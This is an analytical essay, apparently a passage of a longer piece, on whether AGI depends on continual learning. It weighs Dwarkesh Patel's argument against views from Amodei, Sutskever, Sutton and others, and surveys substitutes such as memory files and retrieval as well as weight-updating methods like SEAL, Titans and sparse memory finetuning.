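Many people say AI is used only modestly outside programming because firms always take years to adopt a new technology. In the December essay, Patel calls this explanation "cope", a comforting excuse. His main argument, borrowed from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that skilled immigrants find work quickly in economies that are new to them, so a system with the same abilities should too. It could even be easier to employ, since it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could take on more without risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel argues that if models could do their work, firms would already be paying trillions for them.

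Slow sales don't prove that a product is deficient, as the DUV 248 lithography machine showed. The immigrant comparison partly answers this objection, because employers already have what they need to use a person, such as managers, training and a payroll, and a truly human-like system could fit into much of that. It would fit less easily into the law on who pays for a mistake.

Even if Patel is right that the models lack something, slow adoption doesn't show what it is, because a system that learned quickly but made serious errors at random would also be hard to employ. The central dispute is between Patel and Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who said on the podcast that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if AI progress stopped, because data on each task is easy to collect. Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in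 that case.

### The argument as premises

Patel's case depends on three premises:

1. Most jobs require lasting improvement from experience.
2. No other capability can take the place of that improvement.
3. No existing trend leads to continual learning, while the other capabilities are improving steadily.

If all three premises are true, AGI should arrive when continual learning does. If doubts about the premises are unrelated, their probabilities multiply, as task qualities do in an O-ring model, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of each should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three. If any premise is false, AGI could still be far away, but this argument would no longer be a reason to think so.

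Each premise has critics. In a reply below the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but doubted that models were held back by an inability to learn on the job. In June 2025 models still did worse than programmers who had three hours for a task, and he thought this was usually because the models were bad at acting on their own or were confused.

People who think that other strengths can make up for a missing capability expect long inputs, notes and superhuman skill in other areas to substitute for continual learning.

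People who expect the gap to close quickly deny the claim about trends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In another reply below Patel's June essay, a co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research. He imagines that the developer will start crudely, by training the model further each week, and later each day, on data that includes the model's own work. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the learning algorithm that researchers have failed to find for decades.

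People who locate the weak links in the economy can accept all three premises. They disagree with Patel about what slow adoption shows.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a capability that isn't on any trend is hard to date but won't necessarily arrive late. Patel's forecast is consistent with this. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He could see no obvious route to it, but noted that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was only seven years old at the time.

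Continual learning might also not be the last missing capability. Patel expects AI companies to have made significant progress on it by 2030, but he also expects to still be saying then that AGI needs "X, Y, and Z". He defines AGI, roughly, as a system that can fully automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He points out that researchers have already solved several problems that once looked like the final bottleneck, including reasoning. On this view, continual learning sets only the earliest date for AGI, as the hydrogen network did for the hydrogen car. His forecasts from December 2025 fit this view, since he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and expected AGI in the next decade or two.

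Continual learning may not have a single arrival date either. Patel expects it to develop as in-context learning did, which GPT-3 showed could be powerful in 2020 and which researchers are still improving. Cost could also spread the arrival over years. A computer serves a model efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once with the same weights. By Patel's rough estimate, a person with a private, continually updated copy might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently, while a large company could keep its own copy busy. Large employers might therefore have a model that learns on the job well before everyone else.

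### Different accounts of what is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that the emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He added that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. The system he wants to build would be like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If AGI means a system of this kind, the claim that AGI has to wait for the ability to learn is true almost by definition.

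But Sutskever says the most fundamental gap is in generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He compares a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice with one who does very well after 100 hours. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks that models are a more extreme version of the first. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours, largely by sensing how well she is doing. A system that remembered all its experience but generalised like the first student would learn little from it. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. He believes that there is a principle behind human learning and has ideas about what it is, but he would not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can check them.

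Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general case for learning that never stops, which they call the big world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to adjust when its situation changes. More training beforehand doesn't remove this need, because there is always more to learn than the training data contains.

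This is a good argument that a capable system must keep updating something, but it doesn't show that the system must update its weights. Javed accepts that the model's current input can hold part of what it learns, but insists that the weights must change too. He mentions people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine a written note having that effect, but this example is about movement, and much office work may be different.

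Sutton and Javed also say that current systems lack the ability to form their own abstractions, use them to learn how the world behaves, and plan with what they learn. A model that learned every day but couldn't do this would still fall short of what Sutton and Javed mean by intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants AGI to be consistent across all cognitive tasks. This is the minimum rule, and it does not single out learning. By this standard, a system that learned perfectly on the job but failed at some simple kind of reasoning would not count as AGI.

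In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla who also worked at OpenAI, says that AI agents aren't intelligent enough, can't use computers well, don't handle enough kinds of input, such as images, and can't learn continually. He thought it would take "about a decade" to work through these problems. The interview's title is about AGI, but his estimate was for agents that one could employ like an intern. He based it on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

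By December, Karpathy had changed his mind about part of this. He had called agents "slop" in October, but was now calling them "alien tools", as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that he credited better models and their ability to stay on a task for longer. Neither of these is continual learning. As Greenblatt had suggested in June 2025, a lack of continual learning does not seem to have been what was holding agents back that year, at least in programming. Patel had already treated software as a special case, so this is only mild evidence against his view of other work.

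Unlike the engineers in Hughes's history, researchers who agree that AI lacks something have not agreed on what is missing, which makes it harder to direct effort at the right problem.

### Is forgetting the obstacle?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of old abilities during new training. A network with two weights can show how it happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct.

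The developer now trains the network on a new example, (1, 0), for which it gives 1 but the right answer is 3. Training changes only w₁, because w₂ has no effect on this answer. When w₁ reaches 3, the new answer is right, but the old input (1, 1) now gives 4. Training on both examples together would have found w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give the right answer for both. Large networks also use the same weights for many things, so a change that helps with one can harm the others.

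Javed says that developers avoid this by training on large batches. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects data from many users before it updates the model that completes their code. This doesn't help a single user who wants to teach a model something specific through corrections that arrive one at a time.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His cure gives each weight its own step size, which sets how far a single round of training can move it. The network also learns these step sizes. Most weights would hardly move, which protects what they store. In the example, holding w₁ still would save the old answer but prevent the network from learning the new one. Sutton therefore also adds new units with random weights and uses training to find the useful ones. If the example gains a third weight whose input is 1 for the new case and 0 for the old one, setting it to 2 gets both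 answers right.

Sutton and his colleagues have published continual backprop, a method for adding units. Oak Lab hopes to combine it with the step sizes over the next couple of years, so "totally curable" is still a forecast. Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing model, which means they would have to train a new one from scratch. He expects results to get worse before they improve, which makes the route unattractive to companies with a product to sell.

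In May 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen doubted that catastrophic forgetting is the real problem. The two-weight example gives his doubt some support, because the developer only has to keep the old example and train on it again. The principle is simple, but applying it to a large model is expensive.

Choosing what to learn from a new example is harder. When Patel rewrites a model's paragraph, the model could conclude that he likes shorter sentences, that he dislikes the opening, or that this one topic needs a different tone. It could not determine which is right from a perfect memory of what it knew before. Greenblatt, in his reply to Patel, places the gap here, saying he thinks models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well and learn less from each attempt. He regards both as differences of degree and says models are improving at them, but he gives no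 rate of improvement that could be used to predict when they will learn as well as people.

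## The view that other strengths can make up for the missing one

Amodei thinks AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solves continual learning. In a podcast of 30 July 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". Amodei answered by imagining a Nobel prizewinner in biology who can't read new textbooks or absorb new information. He thought she would be at a real disadvantage, but that ten million of her would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

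Amodei added that the models are better off than she is, because they take in information while they work. This is in-context learning, and its limit is the context window, the longest input a model can handle at once. He saw no reason why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what he estimated a person hears in a lifetime. (Over 80 years that is about 3,400 words a day, or 23 minutes of talk, so people probably hear several times more.) He thought long windows would fill many of the gaps, but not all.

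His answer contains two separate claims. The first is that other abilities can substitute for continual learning so well that nobody would notice it was missing. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The second, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes in the same article, is that AI would have a transformational impact even if models still lacked continual learning. A system could have that impact without being AGI, so only Lambert's claim challenges the idea that AGI has to wait for continual learning. Amodei, who calls AGI a meaningless term, mostly argues about impact.

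By February 2026 he had moved towards Lambert's claim. He told Patel that two existing abilities "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. One is the breadth that comes from training, since a model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics. The other is in-context learning, which he said is like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He wasn't sure the two would be enough, but he expected them to get most of the way there.

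Amodei's best evidence is programming. He said that unfamiliarity with users' code is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel replied that a codebase is a ready-made external memory, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought this conceded the point, because the model gets by reading a codebase the same knowledge that a new programmer may need six months to learn. Both can be right. Reading replaces experience when somebody has written down what the experience would teach, so the disagreement is about how many jobs have such a record, or could have one.

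### Four ways to imitate learning on the job

Suppose a client says on Monday that she never wants jokes cut from her videos, and the system has to follow that instruction on Friday with the same weights.

The simplest method is to keep everything in the input. The harness adds each message, draft and correction to the earlier ones, and the model processes all of it whenever it answers. A remark the client made on Monday is still there on Friday, word for word, along with the joke that prompted it.

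The difficulty is the length of the windows. Transformer reported in January 2026 that several models had windows of one to two million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of reading for a person. Six months of full-time reading is about 20 million tokens, and Patel suggested that a model might need 10 to 100 million to match six months on the job. He also said that windows had hardly grown since reaching 128,000 tokens, which understates the progress, and that users find models get worse at using very long inputs. Amodei attributes the second problem to developers training models on shorter inputs than they later offer to customers. He calls long windows an engineering problem. Long windows are expensive because the chips have to hold working data for every token, separately for each user.

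Memory files, notes that a harness carries from one session to the next, require far fewer resources. But anything the model didn't write down is lost. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that the model has to choose what to save before it's clear what comes next.

A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on Anthropic's research, describes Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude's notes placed a building on the east side of a mountain, but it was actually at the western entrance to the cave that leads through the mountain, so each time Claude left the building, it acted as though it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic next had the model compare its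 notes with the full log of the session, a step that researchers call dreaming. The model found the mistake, corrected the note and reached the city on the far side. This worked because the log contained a plain fact that contradicted the note, and there may never be such a fact to correct a mistaken note about a client's taste.

A third method, retrieval, keeps all the old material in a database outside the model. For each new request, a search program picks out passages that look relevant and adds them to the input. The database can be as large as the owner likes, and nobody has to guess in advance what will matter later, but the search program has to pick the right passages. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, Claude's memory system routinely brings up irrelevant things, such as linking a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Passages that the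 search misses do more harm, because nobody sees that they are missing. And if a preference shows only as a pattern across a hundred edits, no single passage contains it.

Finally, the developer can retrain the model often. This changes the weights, so it is more a slow form of continual learning than a substitute for it. To limit forgetting, developers mix old data with the new, or they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. According to Transformer, each set takes up only as much memory as a short phone video, so a developer could keep one for every client. LoRA suits small adjustments but not large changes in skill. Monday's remark also has no effect until the next round of training, and one remark is very little to train on.

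Jessy Lin of Engram, a start-up whose models are "always training", argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models are now limited less by raw intelligence than by new and changing contexts, and that knowledge of those contexts belongs in the weights. Engram has a commercial interest in this view. Fixed weights also have an advantage. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that if a model keeps learning after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

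A harness can combine these methods so that they cover some of each other's gaps. A long context window holds today's work, notes hold the rules, and retrieval finds the old cases. All three make the model better informed but not more skilled, which is the point of Patel's saxophone example.

### A task, or one way of doing tasks?

In Jones and Tonetti's farming example, every farm has to till the soil, but it doesn't have to use an ox. AI work may also have a necessary task that can be done in more than one way. Nearly every employer needs work that fits her circumstances, and fits them better over time. General ability, however great, can't replace that fit, so the fit is a complement to everything else the worker does. A model can provide it through lasting changes to its weights or through a file of notes.

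A substitute can help a lot without being very good. In the earlier ten-part example, nine parts were at 1 and one was at 0.1. If notes and long context windows raise the weak part to 0.5, the harmonic mean rises from 0.53 to 0.91, but the minimum rule and Kremer's product both give only 0.5. Anyone who expects a half-good substitute to be nearly enough is therefore assuming a mild weak-link rule, such as the harmonic mean.

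Learning may be needed in all ten tasks, rather than being just one of the ten. Suppose every task depends on it slightly, with d = 0.2 in Hidalgo and Stojkoski's formula, and the substitute is again half as good as the real thing. Each task is then done at 0.9, and so is the average, but Kremer's product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. When errors compound, a small handicap in every task can reduce output more than a large one in a single task. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the substitution view, and it gets worse as jobs get longer.

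### An editor, both ways

Patel asked Amodei when a model would be able to pick up what one of Patel's video editors knows after six months. The editors spend months learning what his audience likes, what Patel likes, and how he weighs one against the other.

A new human editor might cut a long pause in her first week, and the client might restore it because the guest was deciding whether to admit something. She doesn't turn this into a rule, but over the next fifty episodes she gets better at telling such pauses from empty ones. By the sixth month she leaves the right ones in without being asked.

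Before making its first cut, the system Amodei describes would use a computer to go through the earlier interviews and their edit history, read what viewers wrote online, and ask the client and his staff questions. It could study years of restored pauses, including corrections that the client gave to editors who have since left. Amodei said that limited skill at using a computer was one of the things holding this back. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that within one to three years a model would match the editor with six months on the job.

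How well this works depends on what records exist. If the client saved each version before and after his changes, the system can compare them. If he always telephoned the editor, the system has nothing to read. The material is also video, which models have handled less well than text. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, judged that models could hold text in working memory at least as well as people but still lagged with images and sound. They were writing about GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

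The length of the job matters as well. Patel said models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and that he couldn't help them improve the way he could an employee. Suppose a new editor starts at five out of ten and improves by a point a month until she reaches nine. She matches the model in her third month, her average matches the model's after five months, and it is higher from then on. On these numbers, the model is the better choice for a single wedding video, but the editor is better for a weekly show that runs longer than five months.

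The model's rating of 7 could rise, however. In June 2025 Patel had rated models at about five out of ten for a similar mix of work. Both ratings are loose impressions, but a gain of two points in eight months would have come from new models, without any learning on the job. At that pace, the model would also reach 9, in its ninth month. Patel could fairly reply that a new release is better at editing in general but knows no more about this client than the last one did.

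### When only the best attempt counts

Amodei's claim about ten million prizewinners relies on a different argument. In Kremer's model a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, and it is not obvious why ten million scientists who all lack one capability would be better substitutes. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni gives a possible reason in his blog, Experimental History. He distinguishes weak-link problems, such as food safety and car engines, from strong-link problems, such as music and venture capital. Strong-link problems follow Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, so the best work counts and bad work barely matters. Mastroianni considers science a strong-link problem because good theories last and bad ones eventually disappear.

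If he is right, a weakness that spoils most attempts does little harm as long as some succeed. With a one-in-a-million chance of a breakthrough per attempt, ten million independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one. But if the breakthrough requires the missing ability, no number of attempts will produce it. A biologist who needs a year with one difficult organism before she notices anything odd about it may be doing work that requires that ability. Taken literally, Amodei's example also implies that his prizewinners couldn't read one another's papers. Actual models can, so the example understates what they can do.

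The argument works best where failures have minor consequences and someone can recognise a success. A mathematician can run thousands of proof attempts through a proof-checking program and keep one that passes. Software with thorough tests is similar, and so is choosing a video title from a list of fifty. Drug discovery fits less well, because each candidate takes up laboratory time before anyone knows whether it works. The argument doesn't apply to bookkeeping, nursing or computer security, where every mistake affects the client.

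The same occupation can include both weak-link and strong-link work. In Mastroianni's example from medicine, a patient who needs a wart removed mainly wants to avoid a bad doctor, while a patient with a terminal disease needs an exceptional one. Science is mixed too. One reader commented on his post that much research answers small practical questions, such as whether a common drug works, and that the average quality of those studies matters a lot. Editing a weekly show is mostly weak-link work because the audience sees every episode.

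### Arranging work around a weakness

People have weak capabilities too. Few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads or repeat a conversation from last March word for word. People make up for this with calculators and written records, and they build organisations that don't depend on anyone's memory. A nurse starting a morning shift did not see what happened on the ward overnight, but she can learn most of what she needs from the patient's chart. If AGI meant reaching human level without any aids, the humans in the comparison would have to work without calculators and charts as well.

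Such aids have limits. Transformer compares today's models to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He manages, but few people would hire him. A model is less restricted because it can read several novels' worth of notes before each job, far more text than Leonard can fit on his skin.

Employers can also change the work to suit AI. They can record meetings, write down the reason for each correction, and divide a long project into short jobs that each begin from a document. Programmers were doing much of this before language models existed, because they needed code, tests and a history of changes that future colleagues could follow. Amodei's success story therefore comes from a field that was unusually well prepared for AI. In other fields, someone has to write this information down, and experienced workers find some of what they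 know hard to put into words.

The client could instead divide the editor's job, giving the captions and rough cuts to the machine and the final cut to a person, who would then have more time for it, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. This might work very well for the client, but it would not make the machine an AGI on a strict definition, because a person would still be supplying the missing capability.

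### Does the imitation last?

Khoja and Hiscott call the use of long context windows in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", because a strong working memory gives a false impression of a long-term one. They think this is impractical over weeks or months, since the model starts afresh with every session. They consider a dedicated solution essential, perhaps through lasting changes to the weights.

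This is a good objection to long windows used alone, but it is weaker against notes and retrieval, which survive the end of a session and which their article does not consider as an alternative. They also don't test how quickly the imitation breaks down, which researchers can measure. Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Khoja co-authored a proposed definition of AGI based on human cognitive abilities, and for that purpose it makes sense to say that someone who looks everything up doesn't have a good memory. But a client who makes a remark on Monday and gets the right cut on Friday has no reason to care where the system stored the remark.

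Khoja and Hiscott quote Amodei as saying in August 2025 that developers might train a model specially to learn from its context, or even update its weights while it processes that context. Updating the weights this way would be continual learning by most definitions, so Amodei and Patel may disagree less about what a good worker needs than about how much of it existing methods can supply.

Patel's other objection, that developers can't train every skill in advance, is weaker here because Amodei's approach doesn't require them to. The biologist with the macrophages could put twenty labelled slides into the model's input, and the model might sort the rest without any training for her laboratory. But she has many such tasks in a day, and for each one somebody has to collect the examples and the harness has to retrieve them at the right moment. The model also has to infer from twenty slides how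 to identify macrophages in her laboratory, and Sutskever thinks models are much worse than people at this kind of generalisation.

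## The view that the gap will close quickly

Some people agree with Patel that AGI needs continual learning and disagree only about how long it will take. Khoja and Hiscott, who argued in October 2025 that long context windows can't stand in for long-term memory, still expect AGI within a few years. They think long-term memory is the only missing capability that needs a breakthrough, and that the breakthrough will probably be similar in size to ones the field has made recently.

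### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott start from the definition of AGI that Khoja helped to write. It scores a model on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, vision and working memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. For each ability on which the models lost many marks, they estimate how big an advance would close the gap. The smallest is the steady research and engineering that AI companies already do. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as OpenAI's step to reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as happened with the pretrained Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

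They expect steady engineering to fix everything except long-term memory storage, their name for continual learning. Most of their evidence comes from vision. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8, while people average 88.9. At that pace, models would match people about ten months after GPT-5. For false answers, they compare companies. GPT-5 made things up on more than 30 per cent of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often, so at least one company already knew how to do better.

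GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott call it the gap with the most uncertain timing, but they guess that one standard breakthrough will be enough to close it. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

A model that was perfect at nine abilities and had no long-term memory would score 90, so to pass 95 it would also need more than half the marks for memory. The score is an arithmetic mean, so strong abilities can normally make up for a weak one, but a pass mark this high makes the score behave much more like a weak-link rule.

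Khoja's two dates also imply that he expects the yearly odds to improve. The chance of such a model appearing works out at about 20 per cent a year for the three years to the end of 2028. If none exists by then, the chance over the next two years is 60 per cent, or about 37 per cent a year. That rise would make sense if the lagging part is drawing effort in the way Hughes and Rosenberg described.

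The weakest step in the argument concerns world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott still class world modelling as a problem that steady engineering can solve, arguing that general progress "is a tide that lifts many boats". They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it may need a more fundamental advance. If he is right, two capabilities need a breakthrough. If each breakthrough independently has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by some date, the chance that both arrive by then is only 49 per cent.

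It is also hard to judge the size of a breakthrough before anyone has made it. The move to reasoning models, for example, looks like a standard step now partly because it worked.

### Douglas's deadline

In December 2025, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

On a strict reading, that means a widely available model that keeps changing its weights as it works and gets better at the job. There was no such model by early December 2026. An October opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, called such models "only a matter of time" and suggested that safety worries might be holding the companies back. In November Noeri, a start-up co-founded by Yejin Choi, raised $110 million to build AI that improves on the job, and described today's models as "frozen once training is done". Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges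 from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) reports that the reasoning models firms use don't learn continuously, so staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. Start-ups that sell a remedy have a reason to stress the problem, but Patel, who sells none, also wrote in August about continual learning as something still to come.

The closest product on the market was probably Cursor's programming model, which the company has retrained on its users' sessions as often as every five hours. This changes the weights after release, but, as Javed pointed out, the updates are pooled across users, so a single user can't teach the model something of her own.

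Douglas may have meant something looser, such as a system that seems to its users to learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, expects memory files to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models handle notes better. As an example of the older problem, it cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that treats a note at the start of its input as important even when it is irrelevant to the question, while Claude ignores the same note. Devotion AI Labs, the company in Tech.eu's report, is trying a related approach. It trains a separate model on how a client's organisation works, and that model rewrites each request before it reaches the large, fixed model. The company's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks these systems fail to learn from a firm's experience mainly because of how people design and deploy them, and not necessarily because of a basic limit of the models.

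If good notes count as a satisfying solution, Douglas has a reasonable argument. But it would support Amodei's claim that other methods can substitute for continual learning, and would help little in forecasting when a model will be able to learn lasting skills.

### Methods that change the weights

Research is well ahead of products. Several methods already let a language model change some of its weights after training, and they differ in what they change and how they preserve old knowledge.

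SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the method that caught the public's attention. The paper, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), starts from the observation that students learn better from notes in their own words than from the textbook. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. Ordinary training on that list, using the LoRA technique, then changes a small set of extra weights. Afterwards the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If its answers improve, the developers reinforce its tendency to write notes like those.

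Training on the plain passages gave 33.5 per cent correct answers, and training on the model's own notes gave 47.0. In a second experiment, the model chose how to vary a puzzle's examples and which training settings to use. Its success rate was 72.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before it had practised choosing and zero with no training on the puzzle. The jump from zero to 72.5 per cent was widely repeated, including in the Mint column, but it comes from only eight puzzles with five attempts each, or 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew a model of this size could solve with the right training settings. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose good settings, which is useful, but learning a job takes much more. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a model could in principle rewrite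 any part of itself, including its harness, but that both studies let it choose only training data and settings.

The puzzle experiment relies on an older method called test-time training. When a new puzzle arrives, the software makes extra examples by rotating, flipping and resizing the ones supplied, briefly trains the model on them, asks it for the answer, and then undoes the training. In the earlier network with two weights, test-time training would move w₁ from 1 to 3 to answer the new case and then move it back to 1. Undoing the training preserves what the model had already learned but discards what it learned from the puzzle, so the method is continual learning only if someone finds a safe way to save the changes.

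Google's researchers have designed networks that keep changing as they process text. Titans, from the end of 2024, puts a small memory network beside the main one. The main network's weights stay fixed, while the memory network adjusts its own weights whenever its prediction of the text is badly off and lets old associations fade. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, goes further by updating parts of a network at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay that explains both designs, describes a standard Transformer as having memory at two extreme speeds. Attention, which looks back over the current input, adapts at once and keeps nothing, while the weights keep everything and never adapt. Hope, the model built on Nested Learning, adds intermediate speeds with a chain of blocks. Some update after every short stretch of text and others much more rarely,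 so the slow blocks can retain what the fast ones overwrite.

In the most informative test of the idea, a model received material on two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, its ability to translate the first language collapsed once it received material on the second. With three levels of memory blocks added, it translated the first almost as well as if it had never seen the second.

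Jessy Lin of Engram worked earlier on a more surgical method. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a language model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each word fragment consults 128. To teach the model a fact, they change only the slots that the fact uses heavily and that other text seldom uses. Each slot's score is

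(slot's share of all lookups for the new fact) × log[1001/(b + 1)]

where b is the number of samples of ordinary text, out of 1,000, in which the slot was active. A slot active in every sample scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so training never touches it no matter how busy it was. Of two slots that the new fact uses equally, one that was active in nine samples scores almost seven times as high as one that was active in half of them. The highest-scoring 500 slots change and the rest stay as they were. This resembles the third weight in the earlier example, which fixed the new case because the old case made no use of it.

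The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and checked how well it still answered unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary retraining, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by 11 per cent with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. As with SEAL, the lessons were facts. The researchers paraphrased each one 64 times to fill a training batch, which nobody could do with a video editor's sense of which pause to keep. The original method also needed a model built with a memory table from the start, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the table to existing models and reports little forgetting there too. Companies may therefore not have to train new models from scratch to use the method.

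Continual backpropagation, a method from Sutton and his colleagues, addresses a different problem. A network that learns one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained an image classifier on a long series of small tasks and found that its accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent near the start to 77 per cent by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation keeps replacing the least useful units with new random ones during training. This preserves the network's ability to learn and keeps important units, but it doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, so Sutton plans to combine it with a separate step size for each weight.

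| Method | What changes | When | Protection against forgetting | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A small set of extra weights | When a new passage or puzzle arrives | Keeping the update small | Models of 1 billion weights (puzzles) and 7 billion (passages) |
| Test-time training | Usually a small set of extra weights | Before answering one question | Undoing the change afterwards | 1 billion weights, in the SEAL experiments |
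| Titans | A separate memory network | While reading | Main network stays fixed | 760 million weights |
| Hope | Nearly all the weights, at different speeds | While reading, at the end of each stretch of text | Slow blocks change rarely | 1.3 billion weights; 8 billion for a version that keeps standard attention |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 500 to 10,000 slots out of a million | After each fact or paragraph | Leaving widely used slots alone | 1.3 billion weights |
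| Continual backpropagation | All the weights, with little-used units replaced | Throughout training | Only partial, by keeping useful units | Image classifiers and simulated robots |

By comparison, Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the table has. Greater size could help or hurt, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, said that what he had presented might be enough for continual learning, but that he doubted it.

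### Do the parts only need joining?

The essay on the "continual learning overhang" is more hopeful. An overhang is ability that already exists but can't yet be used. The essay argues that language models have two kinds of memory, both superhuman. Their weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and a context window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book word for word. But they lack a way to move what is in the window into the weights. The methods above are early versions of one. If one of them works at full scale, and no other serious obstacle turns up, models that are already very capable would suddenly begin to accumulate skill, and progress could jump as it seems to have done when developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

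The argument is attractive because it makes the remaining problem sound like engineering, similar to what chipmakers did when they put a film of water under an existing lens. Researchers would have to connect two things that already work, whereas on Patel's account they have to discover how people learn.

Still, connecting components that work alone can be the hard part, as the Army found when its sensors proved too heavy for its aircraft. These methods come from separate projects, and combining them doesn't automatically combine their strengths. Sparse memory finetuning stores lessons well but can't decide what the lesson is. SEAL can write lessons, but to learn which ones are worth writing it needs a set of questions with known answers, which an editor's client doesn't supply. Liu makes a similar complaint about the whole field, including Nested Learning. Researchers still give the model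 neatly packaged data, whereas a person on the job has to notice what is worth learning and work out what problem she is solving.

A reader commenting below the essay argues that the shortage is in training data. Developers train models to use long inputs on books, reports and stitched-together snippets, and hardly any of that material shows someone failing, hearing why, and doing better next time. On this view, Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, and nobody would know because no one has trained it on examples. The objection is optimistic because large companies can buy or record such data, and Cursor's retraining on real sessions is a step towards that.

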